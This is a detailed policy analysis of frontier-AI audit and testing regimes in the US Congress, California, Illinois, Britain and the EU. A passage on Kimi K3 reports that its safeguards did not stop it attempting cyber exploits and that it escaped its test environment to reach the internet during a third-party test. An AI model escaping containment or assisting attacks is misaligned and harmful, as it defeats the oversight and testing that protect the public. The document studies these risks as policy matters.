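The version introduced in July would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that puts "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, regulate the people and businesses that use AI, protect children and decide what their own agencies buy. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the sponsor's summary lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws that the bill would override, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws would survive. California's scheme for designating verifiers would probably be at risk as well.

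The bill grew out of a June draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have gone further and overridden state laws on how companies build AI models. King reports that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it. The sponsors then narrowed the override clause but dropped its time limit, under which the override would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed it. ARI complains that the new clause would restrict the states permanently.

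States would also lose the power to impose their own audits before the federal requirement began. The ban on state laws would apply as soon as the Act took effect, but a company's duty to retain an IVO would begin one year after the first IVO with room for a client got its licence. If the Under Secretary used all 180 days to write the rules, that duty would start no earlier than about a year and a half after the Act took effect, and it would never start if no applicant qualified.

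### Regulatory markets

The bill's design resembles "regulatory markets", an idea that Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed in April 2023. Regulators usually decide both how safe a product must be and which tests or precautions will make it so. Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the government would still set the objectives, but private regulators would compete to find the best way of meeting them. The government would license these firms and could remove those that failed.

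The FRONTIER Act is a milder version of this. A regulator can give orders, while an IVO can only recommend changes, report what it finds and refer violations to the authorities.

Supporters make three arguments for giving the work to private firms. The first is that private firms can recruit experts more easily, because they can set their own salaries and hire without going through the civil service. King expects the new market to attract former engineers from AI companies, veterans of the insurance industry and experts from government AI institutes. Engineers who have recently built frontier models understand them best, but they may also own shares in a former employer or hope to go back. The stricter the Under Secretary is about independence, the fewer of these engineers an IVO can use.

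The argument from flexibility is stronger. King argues that any technical standard Congress wrote into law today would soon be out of date, and that regulating individual models may be the wrong approach if more of the risk comes from how customers adapt them. Under the bill, an IVO has to keep its methods current or lose its licence. A government agency can update its standards too, but federal rulemaking procedure normally requires it to publish a draft and consider public comments first. IVOs would still have to follow the plans that the Under Secretary approved, so how fast their methods could change would depend on how much room those plans left.

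The last argument is that competition will make IVOs better. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, wants a market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". King adds that no developer would want an IVO known to be slow, incompetent or expensive.

### Can officials judge the auditors?

To police the licences, government has to be able to tell good IVOs from bad ones. Hadfield and Clark's approach would be easiest to apply to a product that often causes small harms, because officials could compare results, but catastrophes are too rare for that. Suppose a lax IVO's clients each have a 1-in-100 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and a strict IVO's clients a 1-in-1,000 chance. If each IVO has five clients, then after five years the lax one still has a 78% chance of a clean record and the strict one a 98% chance, so officials would most likely see no catastrophes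 under either.

Reports of lesser incidents would help, since those should be more common. The bill also lets officials act before anyone is hurt, because a licence depends on whether protection is adequate, which a lack of disasters doesn't prove. But then officials have to judge the protection themselves, or at least the methods an IVO used to assess it, and recognise when those methods have become obsolete. The scarcity of these skills is supposed to justify using private firms.

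Supporters can reply that checking an auditor takes fewer people than auditing a company. Under the bill, besides consulting the expert panels, the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings. If a second IVO did that work and disagreed with the first, officials would know where to look, even if they couldn't have found the problem alone. King also wants Congress to invest heavily in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department. CAISI could develop methods that everyone trusts, while other officials handled licensing and enforcement.

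This is a good reply in principle, but the July bill doesn't fund it. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, the June draft would have given CAISI a legal basis and authorised $100 million a year for it. The FRONTIER Act gives CAISI no role. It creates the Under Secretary's post in a single line of its definitions, with no budget or staff. Large developers would pay fees, but only to cover the cost of keeping a register of those developers. The title of one critical essay, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, fairly describes the bill's text.

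Delegation saves a government the most work when a few auditors cover thousands of firms, as they do in accounting. Scott Franklin, one of the Republican co-sponsors, says the FRONTIER Act is aimed at only a "handful" of companies. If three IVOs assess five companies, an agency that can supervise the three properly is close to being able to examine the five itself. Private IVOs may still be useful because they are flexible or further from politics, but in such a small market the government would need almost as many experts of its own.

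### What would the IVOs compete on?

Competition improves the qualities that customers look for in a product. AI companies choose their own IVOs, and King is probably right that they would prefer ones that are quick, competent and cheap. They might also prefer ones that find few problems. The public benefits from an IVO's work but has no say in which IVO a company chooses, and the bill has no rule on when a company may replace one IVO with another.

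This need not lead to a race to the bottom, because every IVO has to apply the same legal standard. The government also receives each report at the same moment as the company, so the company cannot bury an unwelcome one or have it softened after delivery. Most importantly, an IVO must lose its licence if officials discover a serious weakness that it overlooked, but it is safe if it reported the weakness and recommended a good remedy. This gives IVOs a selfish reason to be strict, which King calls a "stark binary incentive".

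Whether the threat of losing a licence is enough to deter leniency depends on the chance of discovery. An IVO that displeases a client may lose a large part of its income within months, because there are so few clients. An IVO that is too lenient loses its licence only if the Under Secretary notices and is willing to act. In a market of two or three IVOs, revocation could also leave several companies without one at once, which would make the threat awkward to carry out. Competition is therefore likely to improve methods only if the agency is competent enough to detect bad work. Otherwise, IVOs have more reason to compete on leniency. The bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report yearly on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

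Some specialists have praised the bill despite these doubts. In a release from Trahan's office, copied by Capitol Releases, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he notes flaws he would like fixed. King reports that Bullock had called the June draft "net-negative as written".

### Where the bill stands

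In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package might reach the House floor in December.

The most important change since then came on 19 November, when Trahan published a new summary of the bill that would make the federal rules a minimum. States could keep laws that protect people more, and the federal rules would override only weaker ones. She had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The wording will matter because a state might require audits of more companies than the federal law does but give auditors less access. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends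 No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether such a law is "more protective". The bill might also lose some industry support, since a federal minimum would bring back the variety of state rules that a single national standard was meant to prevent.

Bills lapse if Congress has not passed them when its term ends in early January, and their sponsors have to introduce them again. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan will therefore be in the majority and Obernolte in the minority. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who joins the House leadership in January, is drafting a competing bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure that would also set a federal minimum, according to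 Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

President Trump would still have to sign any such law, and the Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override his veto. In September he and the heads of the main AI companies agreed a voluntary accord that includes outside auditors. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has encouraged "self-policing" and bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees support in both parties for compulsory rules on frontier developers, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government.

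## State laws in California and Illinois

Congress has not yet voted on federal licences for AI auditors, but two states have passed laws. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 813, under which a state agency will decide which auditors qualify as independent verification organisations (IVOs), and AB 1405, which requires some AI auditors to register. Neither law requires any company to undergo an audit. Illinois's SB 315 requires the largest developers to undergo one every year from 2028, but they can hire auditors without official approval. The FRONTIER Act could override all three laws if Congress passed it in its July form.

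### California's verifiers

SB 813 makes California's Government Operations Agency, which includes the state's Department of Technology, responsible for designating IVOs. By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish application requirements and selection criteria, and develop procedures for suspending or removing IVOs. The enacted text, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), sets no deadline for designating the first IVO, so companies may have to wait well beyond that date to hire one.

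An applicant must submit its qualifications, the methods and benchmarks it proposes to use, and documents that let the agency check its claims. When writing the criteria, the agency must consider whether an IVO can assess an AI system's risks and explain the basis of its assessment, whether its staff have enough technical expertise, and how it handles conflicts of interest. The agency must also consider whether the IVO is independent of the company it assesses. The IVO may accept payment from that company at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

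The procedures for removing an IVO must take account of misleading statements, conflicts of interest, missing documentation, poor cybersecurity and conduct that casts doubt on its competence. The list doesn't include overlooking a serious weakness in a model's protection, for which an IVO would lose its licence under the FRONTIER Act. The Californian agency could treat such a mistake as a sign of incompetence, but it doesn't have to.

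Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report, starting no sooner than a year after its designation. The report summarises the IVO's standards and methods and lists changes to its application, its funding and its rules on independence. The IVO may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes and justifies what it removed. It doesn't have to report its findings about any company or model, so officials may never see an assessment.

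SB 813 also gives IVOs no right to see a company's models, documents or staff, so their access will depend on their contracts. Under an express provision of the Act, nobody has to hire an IVO to develop, sell or operate an AI system in California. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework". That description is more accurate than the statement in the same release by McNerney, the bill's author, that the law establishes independent evaluations of AI.

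The Act requires an IVO to be an "AI auditor", which it defines as someone who audits the controls a company needs to comply with state law. But another clause says that an IVO need not conduct compliance audits to register. The legislature presumably wanted to admit specialists who only assess risk, such as METR. The agency will have to resolve this discrepancy when it writes the criteria.

### The auditor registry

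From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in California to be registered with the Government Operations Agency. A covered audit is the same kind of compliance audit that SB 813 defines. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, already requires large frontier developers to comply with their own published safety frameworks. An auditor checking whether a company had done so would probably need to register, but an evaluator who only measured what a model could do probably would not.

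CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out what an auditor has to tell the agency, which will publish it:

- its name and contact details
- the Californian laws under which it conducts audits
- its certifications and accreditations
- a description of its services in no more than 500 words
- its standard operating procedure, including the standards it applies and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate or reliable

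The auditor may redact trade secrets from the procedure. The auditor doesn't have to pass an examination or show that its methods work, and the agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement. Customers will be able to use the registry to compare how auditors describe themselves, but will have to judge the auditors' quality themselves.

Rules of conduct also bar registered auditors from auditing a system they helped to build, or having any interest in the company that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. A firm can't assign anyone who, as an employee of the company, had a significant role in the audited work during the previous 12 months. Auditors may not look for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version of the bill also barred them from taking one within 12 months of finishing the audit, but the enacted version does not. An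 auditor can therefore accept an offer from the company the day after signing the report, so one who hopes to work there has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

The report must explain the results and their basis, and describe anything within the audit's scope that the auditor couldn't assess, including gaps in the access the company gave. This should make a shallow audit easier to recognise. However, the auditor doesn't have to give the report to anyone but the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require the company to publish it.

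Licensed accountants count as meeting the rules on reports and independence if they follow their profession's standards. Complaints about them go to the California Board of Accountancy. For other auditors, the penalty for breaking the rules is removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General. Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and auditors may not punish employees who do.

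The agency may charge annual fees up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. According to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025), the agency estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors registered and split the full cost equally, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford this more easily than a small nonprofit. The enacted scheme may cost less, and the legislature could pay for part of it.

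### The lost protection from lawsuits

As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have given AI companies a much stronger reason to take part by limiting their liability. The Attorney General would have designated private bodies called multistakeholder regulatory organizations (MROs) for three years at a time. Each MRO would have certified AI models and applications under its own plan for limiting risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape control. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, the victim could have won damages only by proving intentional misconduct.

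Supporters thought companies would accept demanding standards in return for legal certainty. A group of academics and other AI experts wrote that independent experts could keep such standards up to date even though the technology was changing too quickly for ordinary regulators. But the Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2025 analysis, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), called the legal protection "near total immunity" and explained how it could make people less safe.

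In the analysis's example, a company buys a certified AI application for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway, and a pedestrian dies. The family would have no claim against the company or the developer, and the bill's only penalty would be that the MRO lost its designation. The protection would also have discouraged companies from looking for dangers in certified products, since a company that knew about a danger could more easily be accused of causing harm intentionally. MROs might have lowered their standards to compete for customers.

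The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent plaintiffs, also argued that the protection was unnecessary. Courts can already consider whether a company followed good safety standards. If an MRO's standards are good, a company that meets them has a strong defence under existing law, and if they are bad, it doesn't deserve one. This is a good argument, but it leaves out that a developer deciding whether to pay for certification would like to know in advance how much it will help in court.

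At the end of April, McNerney agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption that the developer of a certified product had taken due care. A victim could overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. This seems to have given developers little protection, because someone suing for negligence normally has to produce evidence of carelessness anyway. In May, the Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill back, and the January 2026 version dropped the presumption.

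Under the enacted law, an audit that follows a standard identified by the agency is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. A careful developer can use such an audit as some evidence of its care, though a court might well have admitted it anyway. A critical audit report could help the victim's lawyers if they obtained it. A developer that suspects its safeguards are weak therefore has a legal reason not to hire an IVO, and the companies that volunteer will probably be those expecting a good result.

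The 2025 analysis suggested that the trust of customers and government purchasers might be enough of an incentive, and SB 813 now has to rely on that incentive. This could work if large buyers insist on an assessment by a designated IVO, as many already ask suppliers for security certificates. Until they do, a frontier developer gains little from hiring a designated IVO instead of an evaluator it already knows.

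### From a commission to an agency

The January 2026 version replaced the Attorney General and the MROs with a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency would have set up the commission. The commission would have designated IVOs, advised other state agencies and charged fees to cover its costs. The Senate passed this version on 27 January by 31 votes to 7.

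By June the bill had given the commission seven seats, moved it to the state's consumer-protection agency and expanded its task. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes two levels of standards that the commission would have written. A minimum compliance standard would have shown whether an AI system met state law. IVOs would have applied an advanced safety standard to identify systems that went substantially beyond the law's requirements, so a favourable verdict from an IVO would have had a fairly definite meaning. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, liked the idea of giving careful developers a credible way to prove that they exceed the minimum.

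The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough to judge safety standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It also complained that the bill left unclear whether the standards would be advisory or become binding in practice. TechNet, a trade association, warned that companies might face incompatible definitions of best practice in different states, citing a similar proposal in Ohio and a pilot scheme in Connecticut.

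The legislature removed the commission and both levels of standards in August. The Government Operations Agency now has to consider existing standards and hold working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The Assembly passed this version on 30 August by 67 votes to 6. The Senate accepted it the same day with no votes against. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) gives 39 votes in favour in its roll calls but 37 in its bill history.

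The change addresses the Chamber's complaint about the seven commissioners, but it may leave IVOs without a common standard. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the agency decides whether the applicant is competent. Unless the agency also sets specific standards, two IVOs could assess the same model differently and reach different conclusions, and neither would be wrong under the law. An assessment without a stated standard would be closer to an evaluation than to an audit.

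Newsom has also asked a group of experts to advise by November 2026 on audit standards and on embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer for a sustained period. Under SB 813 the agency must consider standards and best practices from independent experts, so the group's advice could influence the criteria for IVOs but would not bind the agency.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 applies to developers of large foundation models with more than $500 million in annual gross revenue. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that most of the law resembles California's SB 53. A developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and update it every year. The framework covers how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks, protects its models from theft and handles the risks of using them internally. Unlike SB 53, the Illinois law also requires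 the company to hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

The auditor decides whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. The report must describe any material departures, the reasons for them and, where appropriate, how the developer could improve. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough authority. To keep the audit from becoming a formality, the auditor must disclose its methods, the information it reviewed and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign the report.

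Because the law requires a company to follow its framework, the audit covers the company's conduct as well as its paperwork. But SB 315 doesn't require a separate opinion on whether the company's rules are good enough. In this respect the Illinois audit resembles the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit rather than the work of a federal IVO.

The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the task, which should include confidential documents and test results. It is less clear whether an auditor could insist on interviewing staff or running new tests on a model. A company could argue that neither is necessary to find out whether it kept its promises. But an auditor asked to confirm that safeguards work as the company's framework describes could reasonably reply that documents alone might not show this.

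The state's Attorney General and its emergency-management and homeland-security agency can see the audit reports. The public gets a high-level summary on the developer's website, which will show roughly what the auditor concluded but may not show how well the evidence supports it.

Under Illinois's SB 315, auditors need no licence, designation or registration. They must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have agreed on such standards for financial accounts, but frontier AI has none yet, so the first auditors will have to adapt standards from other fields or use their own. New York's RAISE Act, another transparency law for frontier developers, does not require an independent audit.

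### Auditors first or audits first

| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer have an audit? | No | No | Yes, every year |
| Does the state approve the auditor? | Yes, by designation | No, the auditor only registers | No |
| What does the auditor judge? | Risks of an AI system | Compliance with Californian law | Compliance with SB 315, including the developer's own framework |
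| What may the auditor see? | Whatever the contract allows | Whatever the contract or another law allows | All materials reasonably necessary |
| Who must receive the findings? | Nobody specified | The company | The developer; state officials have access, and the public gets a summary |
| Main date | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | Audits from 2028 |

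California came close to the Illinois approach in 2025. A draft of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, and have the results sent to the Attorney General. The legislature removed the requirement. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists several other California bills that lost similar clauses or failed. As of July 2026, the state had not enacted an independent AI audit requirement.

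Business groups, including the Chamber and TechNet, had argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, without standards for audits or for auditors' conduct. The committee concluded that the main obstacle to compulsory audits was the lack of rules on who may conduct them and how. SB 813 and AB 1405 supply some of those rules, which removes one objection to compulsory audits and could make a later mandate easier to pass.

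But new auditors need paying customers before they can hire specialists and gain experience, and California has not given them any. A firm might spend months applying to become an IVO and then find that no frontier developer wants its services. Illinois guarantees a small market but takes a greater risk with quality, because a developer can choose an inexperienced or sympathetic firm, and officials will find out only if they read the reports closely.

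The two approaches could complement each other. A developer that needs an audit in Illinois could hire an IVO whose competence and independence California had already checked. SB 813 directs the agency to accept existing audit reports where it can, so the same audit work might serve both states. However, SB 315 doesn't require developers to choose such an auditor, and the California agency could still be considering its first applicants when the first Illinois audits begin.

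## When government does the testing itself

Illinois will make developers hire an auditor and California will tell them which auditors are qualified, but in both states the developer does the hiring. A government that tests models with its own staff avoids that client relationship. Britain and the United States already do this, using access that developers grant voluntarily. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses.

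### Britain's institute

The UK AI Security Institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in 2025. Its staff test models for dangerous abilities and look for ways to bypass the models' safeguards. No British law obliges a developer to give the institute access, so the two have to agree on what it will see and for how long. The developer gets an expert test before release and can tell customers that a government examined its model. If the institute finds something alarming, it can warn the company and the rest of the government, but it can't stop the release.

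Relying on goodwill has worked fairly well so far. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by its American counterpart. This is a rough comparison, because developers write system cards themselves and the American center may have reported its findings privately. But it fits the difference in resources, as the institute has more than three times the center's staff and almost six times its funding.

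The institute's influence comes partly from its staff. According to Transformer, its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director used to be a chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency. Their warnings are likely to reach ministers, even though no law requires anyone to act on them.

In July 2026 the institute and the American center jointly published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They tested whether its safeguards would stop it from helping with cyberattacks. The safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations, according to a passage quoted by Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China. This finding concerns the model's refusals and is little evidence of its skill, since an attempt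 may fail. Khanna adds that in August, during a performance test by a third party, the model escaped its test environment and reached the open internet. Testers therefore need facilities secure enough to contain such models.

Nobody needs Moonshot's consent to test Kimi K3, because anyone can download its weights. For the same reason, no government can recall it after a bad test result. Testing agreements matter most for unreleased models from companies that keep their weights secret. These are also the models that a warning could still affect.

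### The American center

The American center began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. In President Trump's second term, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By late October 2026 its name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

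Lutnick said that people had long used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and that CAISI would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation, according to the Department of Commerce. CAISI would also be industry's main government contact for testing. It therefore has to help the companies and find fault with their products. Those jobs can be compatible when a company wants to know about a flaw, but they conflict when the finding would delay a release.

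In May 2026 the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the new administration's priorities, as MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports. The announcement soon disappeared from the department's website. White House officials had ordered its removal while they completed an executive order on AI, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times.

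### The June order

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. It covers what AI can do in cyberattacks, and its testing programme has four parts, set out in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026):

1. Security officials develop a classified process for measuring a model's cyber abilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and protects military networks, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
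3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before offering it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer together choose those partners, who can use the model to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order states that these provisions don't authorize compulsory licensing or approval of new models. It doesn't mention CAISI. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency lead the work and consult several officials, including the Commerce Secretary, who acts through the director of NIST. The testing provisions don't cover biological weapons or models that escape control, two of the catastrophic risks in the FRONTIER Act.

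Officials finished the framework by the deadline of 1 August. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details before the White House briefed companies on it, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The framework was still secret in September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive". Because the standard is secret, customers can't tell from his statement whether Astra did well.

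Critics doubt that the programme is voluntary. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House official who worked on the administration's AI strategy, calls it a de facto licensing regime. Soon after Trump signed the order, the administration withdrew public access to Fable and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies. According to the essay, nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to win approval.

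The legal part of this criticism goes too far. Transformer describes the restrictions on Anthropic's models as export controls, so the government was using a power it had before June. But the criticism is right that, in practice, a company has strong reasons to agree when officials who can block its product ask to see it first. Developers recover much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up, so every week of delay costs them money.

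### Departures and silence

The center's leadership was unstable for most of 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, the new director, four days after he started. Burns had come from Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration after refusing the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. The department said publicly only that his replacement, Chris Fall, had the scientific leadership the job required (The Daily Signal, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). The Journal reported that some officials blamed the dispute for Burns's removal. Fall left in July, and a spokesperson told CyberScoop that the director of NIST would stand in. In November the center still had no permanent head.

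Reports also conflict on whether the center stopped working. Hyperdimensional repeats a claim that its staff were under a stop-work order for much of the crisis that followed the release of Mythos, and couldn't talk to other agencies. The Journal's sources say that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the center to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the order, but that it kept testing models and working with other agencies. Two sources told Transformer much the same, and the center seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government took it offline. The evidence that the center stopped publishing is therefore much better than the evidence that it stopped testing, though nearly all of it comes from anonymous sources.

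The halt to publication had exceptions. The assessment of Kimi K3, for example, appeared on NIST's website in July. Khanna complained that the center's recent reports on Chinese models left out propaganda and censorship, which the administration, in its own AI plan, had told the center to study.

The White House described its AI policy as a "whole-of-government effort" and said Cairncross was protecting the public while promoting innovation. There is a reasonable case for moving some of this work to security agencies. They know more about real attacks, and a detailed report on how well a model hacks could help people who want to hack with it. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, accepted this argument in a letter to Cairncross and the White House science director. But he asked them to let the center work alongside the NSA and publish what it could, because outside researchers build on the center's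 results. He also pointed out that the center had used its reports to warn American businesses about security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

By November the White House had asked the center's officials to report to it informally, according to two former officials quoted in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Critics fear political appointees could soften findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the arrangement, but said Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and commissioned a report on AI risks from his science advisers.

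Both outcomes are possible, but so far political attention has given the center little influence. When the administration restricted Anthropic's models in June, Fall reportedly received a briefing on their technical abilities. Transformer concludes that the outcome depended on a struggle among the president's advisers and business leaders, and hardly at all on the center's tests.

### Europe's power to demand access

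The EU's 2024 AI Act gives the Commission powers that the British and American testers lack. Its strictest rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

The Commission's AI Office normally begins by asking a developer for documents. Under Article 92 it may then evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of member state representatives. It can do this if the documents don't settle whether the developer is obeying the law, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission may request access through the model's programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This wording is broad enough to support a request for white-box access, although a developer might dispute whether a particular test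 needed it.

The request must explain its purpose and set a deadline. Refusing can cost a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. The Commission can also restrict the model's sale or order its withdrawal from the European market.

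Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing instead of using its own staff. It can choose them from a scientific panel created under Article 68, whose members must have relevant expertise and be independent of every AI provider. The panel started on 1 June 2026 with 60 members, at least 80% of them from the EU and associated European countries, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

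The panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. A third of the panel's members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. The Commission decides whether to act in both cases. The Commission can open an evaluation without an alert, so the panel can't block an inquiry.

Private evaluators have a role under the Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign to show how they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate models with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. The two main exceptions are for a model similar to one already shown to be safe enough, and for a developer that searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. In the second case, the developer has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether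 the risk is acceptable. That exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help the profession grow. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the Act still applies to it, so it has to show in some other way that it complies.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. TNW's account of the panel, published a month later, mentions no alert, demand for access or appointment of experts to test a model. That is weak evidence that none had occurred, because Article 92 doesn't require the Commission to announce a request. The threat of a fine may also have made companies more cooperative in private. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the first cases will probably concern newer models.

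### Which audits need a public body?

The Code and the Act together divide the work between private evaluators and the state. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) propose a more deliberate division in *Public vs Private Bodies*. They examined nine inspection systems in risky industries, mostly in the United States, including the certification of aircraft, radio equipment and medical software, to see how those where government did more of the work differed from the rest.

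Audits can cover a company's governance, its security or its models. Each kind has three steps: developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in every step. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government only checks the auditors.

Their first criterion is criticality, which combines four conditions:

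- An accident could badly harm people outside the company.
- The risks are poorly understood.
- It is expensive to verify what the company claims.
- The evidence would be dangerous or commercially damaging if it leaked.

Government did more of the auditing in industries where these conditions were strong and in those where a few companies dominated the market. Stein and colleagues explain this as a trade-off in which independence matters more when a mistake could be disastrous, while speed and cost matter more when there are many routine audits.

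The paper's second criterion is efficiency, which for less critical work means considering who already has, or could acquire, enough staff and money, the right expertise and access to the evidence. The third step is to match each kind of audit to an auditor. The paper argues that public bodies should take a direct part in safety-critical tests of models, especially those needing grey-box or white-box access. Private firms under public oversight could handle most audits of governance and security, along with black-box tests.

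Government scientists would run the biological weapons tests on a version of the model without safeguards, because the results are dangerous and few people know how to interpret them. A private firm could check whether managers followed the company's release procedure, as auditors do in other industries, and run a standard set of questions on the public product.

The paper makes a stronger case for the tests than for the security audits. Security audits look critical by the paper's own criteria, because theft of a model's weights would make its safeguards useless, and an auditor who examines the defences against theft will also learn where they are weak. Private firms may have more experience of security audits, but the three-step logic is supposed to consider criticality before experience.

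The evidence from other industries is also limited. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't measure whether any of the nine systems worked. They assumed that a system works better when the auditor suits the risk, then looked at which auditors governments use for which risks. Governments may have chosen badly. The American aviation regulator, for example, delegated much of its certification work to manufacturers' own employees, and Congress tightened the rules after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed. The paper shows that heavy public involvement is normal in critical industries, but not that it makes them safer.

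### The criteria applied to the three governments

| | UK institute | US center and June programme | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does it get access? | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement or legal demand |
| Who does the testing? | Its own staff | The center's staff; security agencies for classified cyber tests | The AI Office or experts it appoints |
| What can the tester do about a bad result? | Warn the developer and other agencies | Warn the developer and other agencies | Require safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model |
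| What does the public learn? | Some results, including in developers' system cards | Little since June 2026 | Article 92 doesn't require publication |

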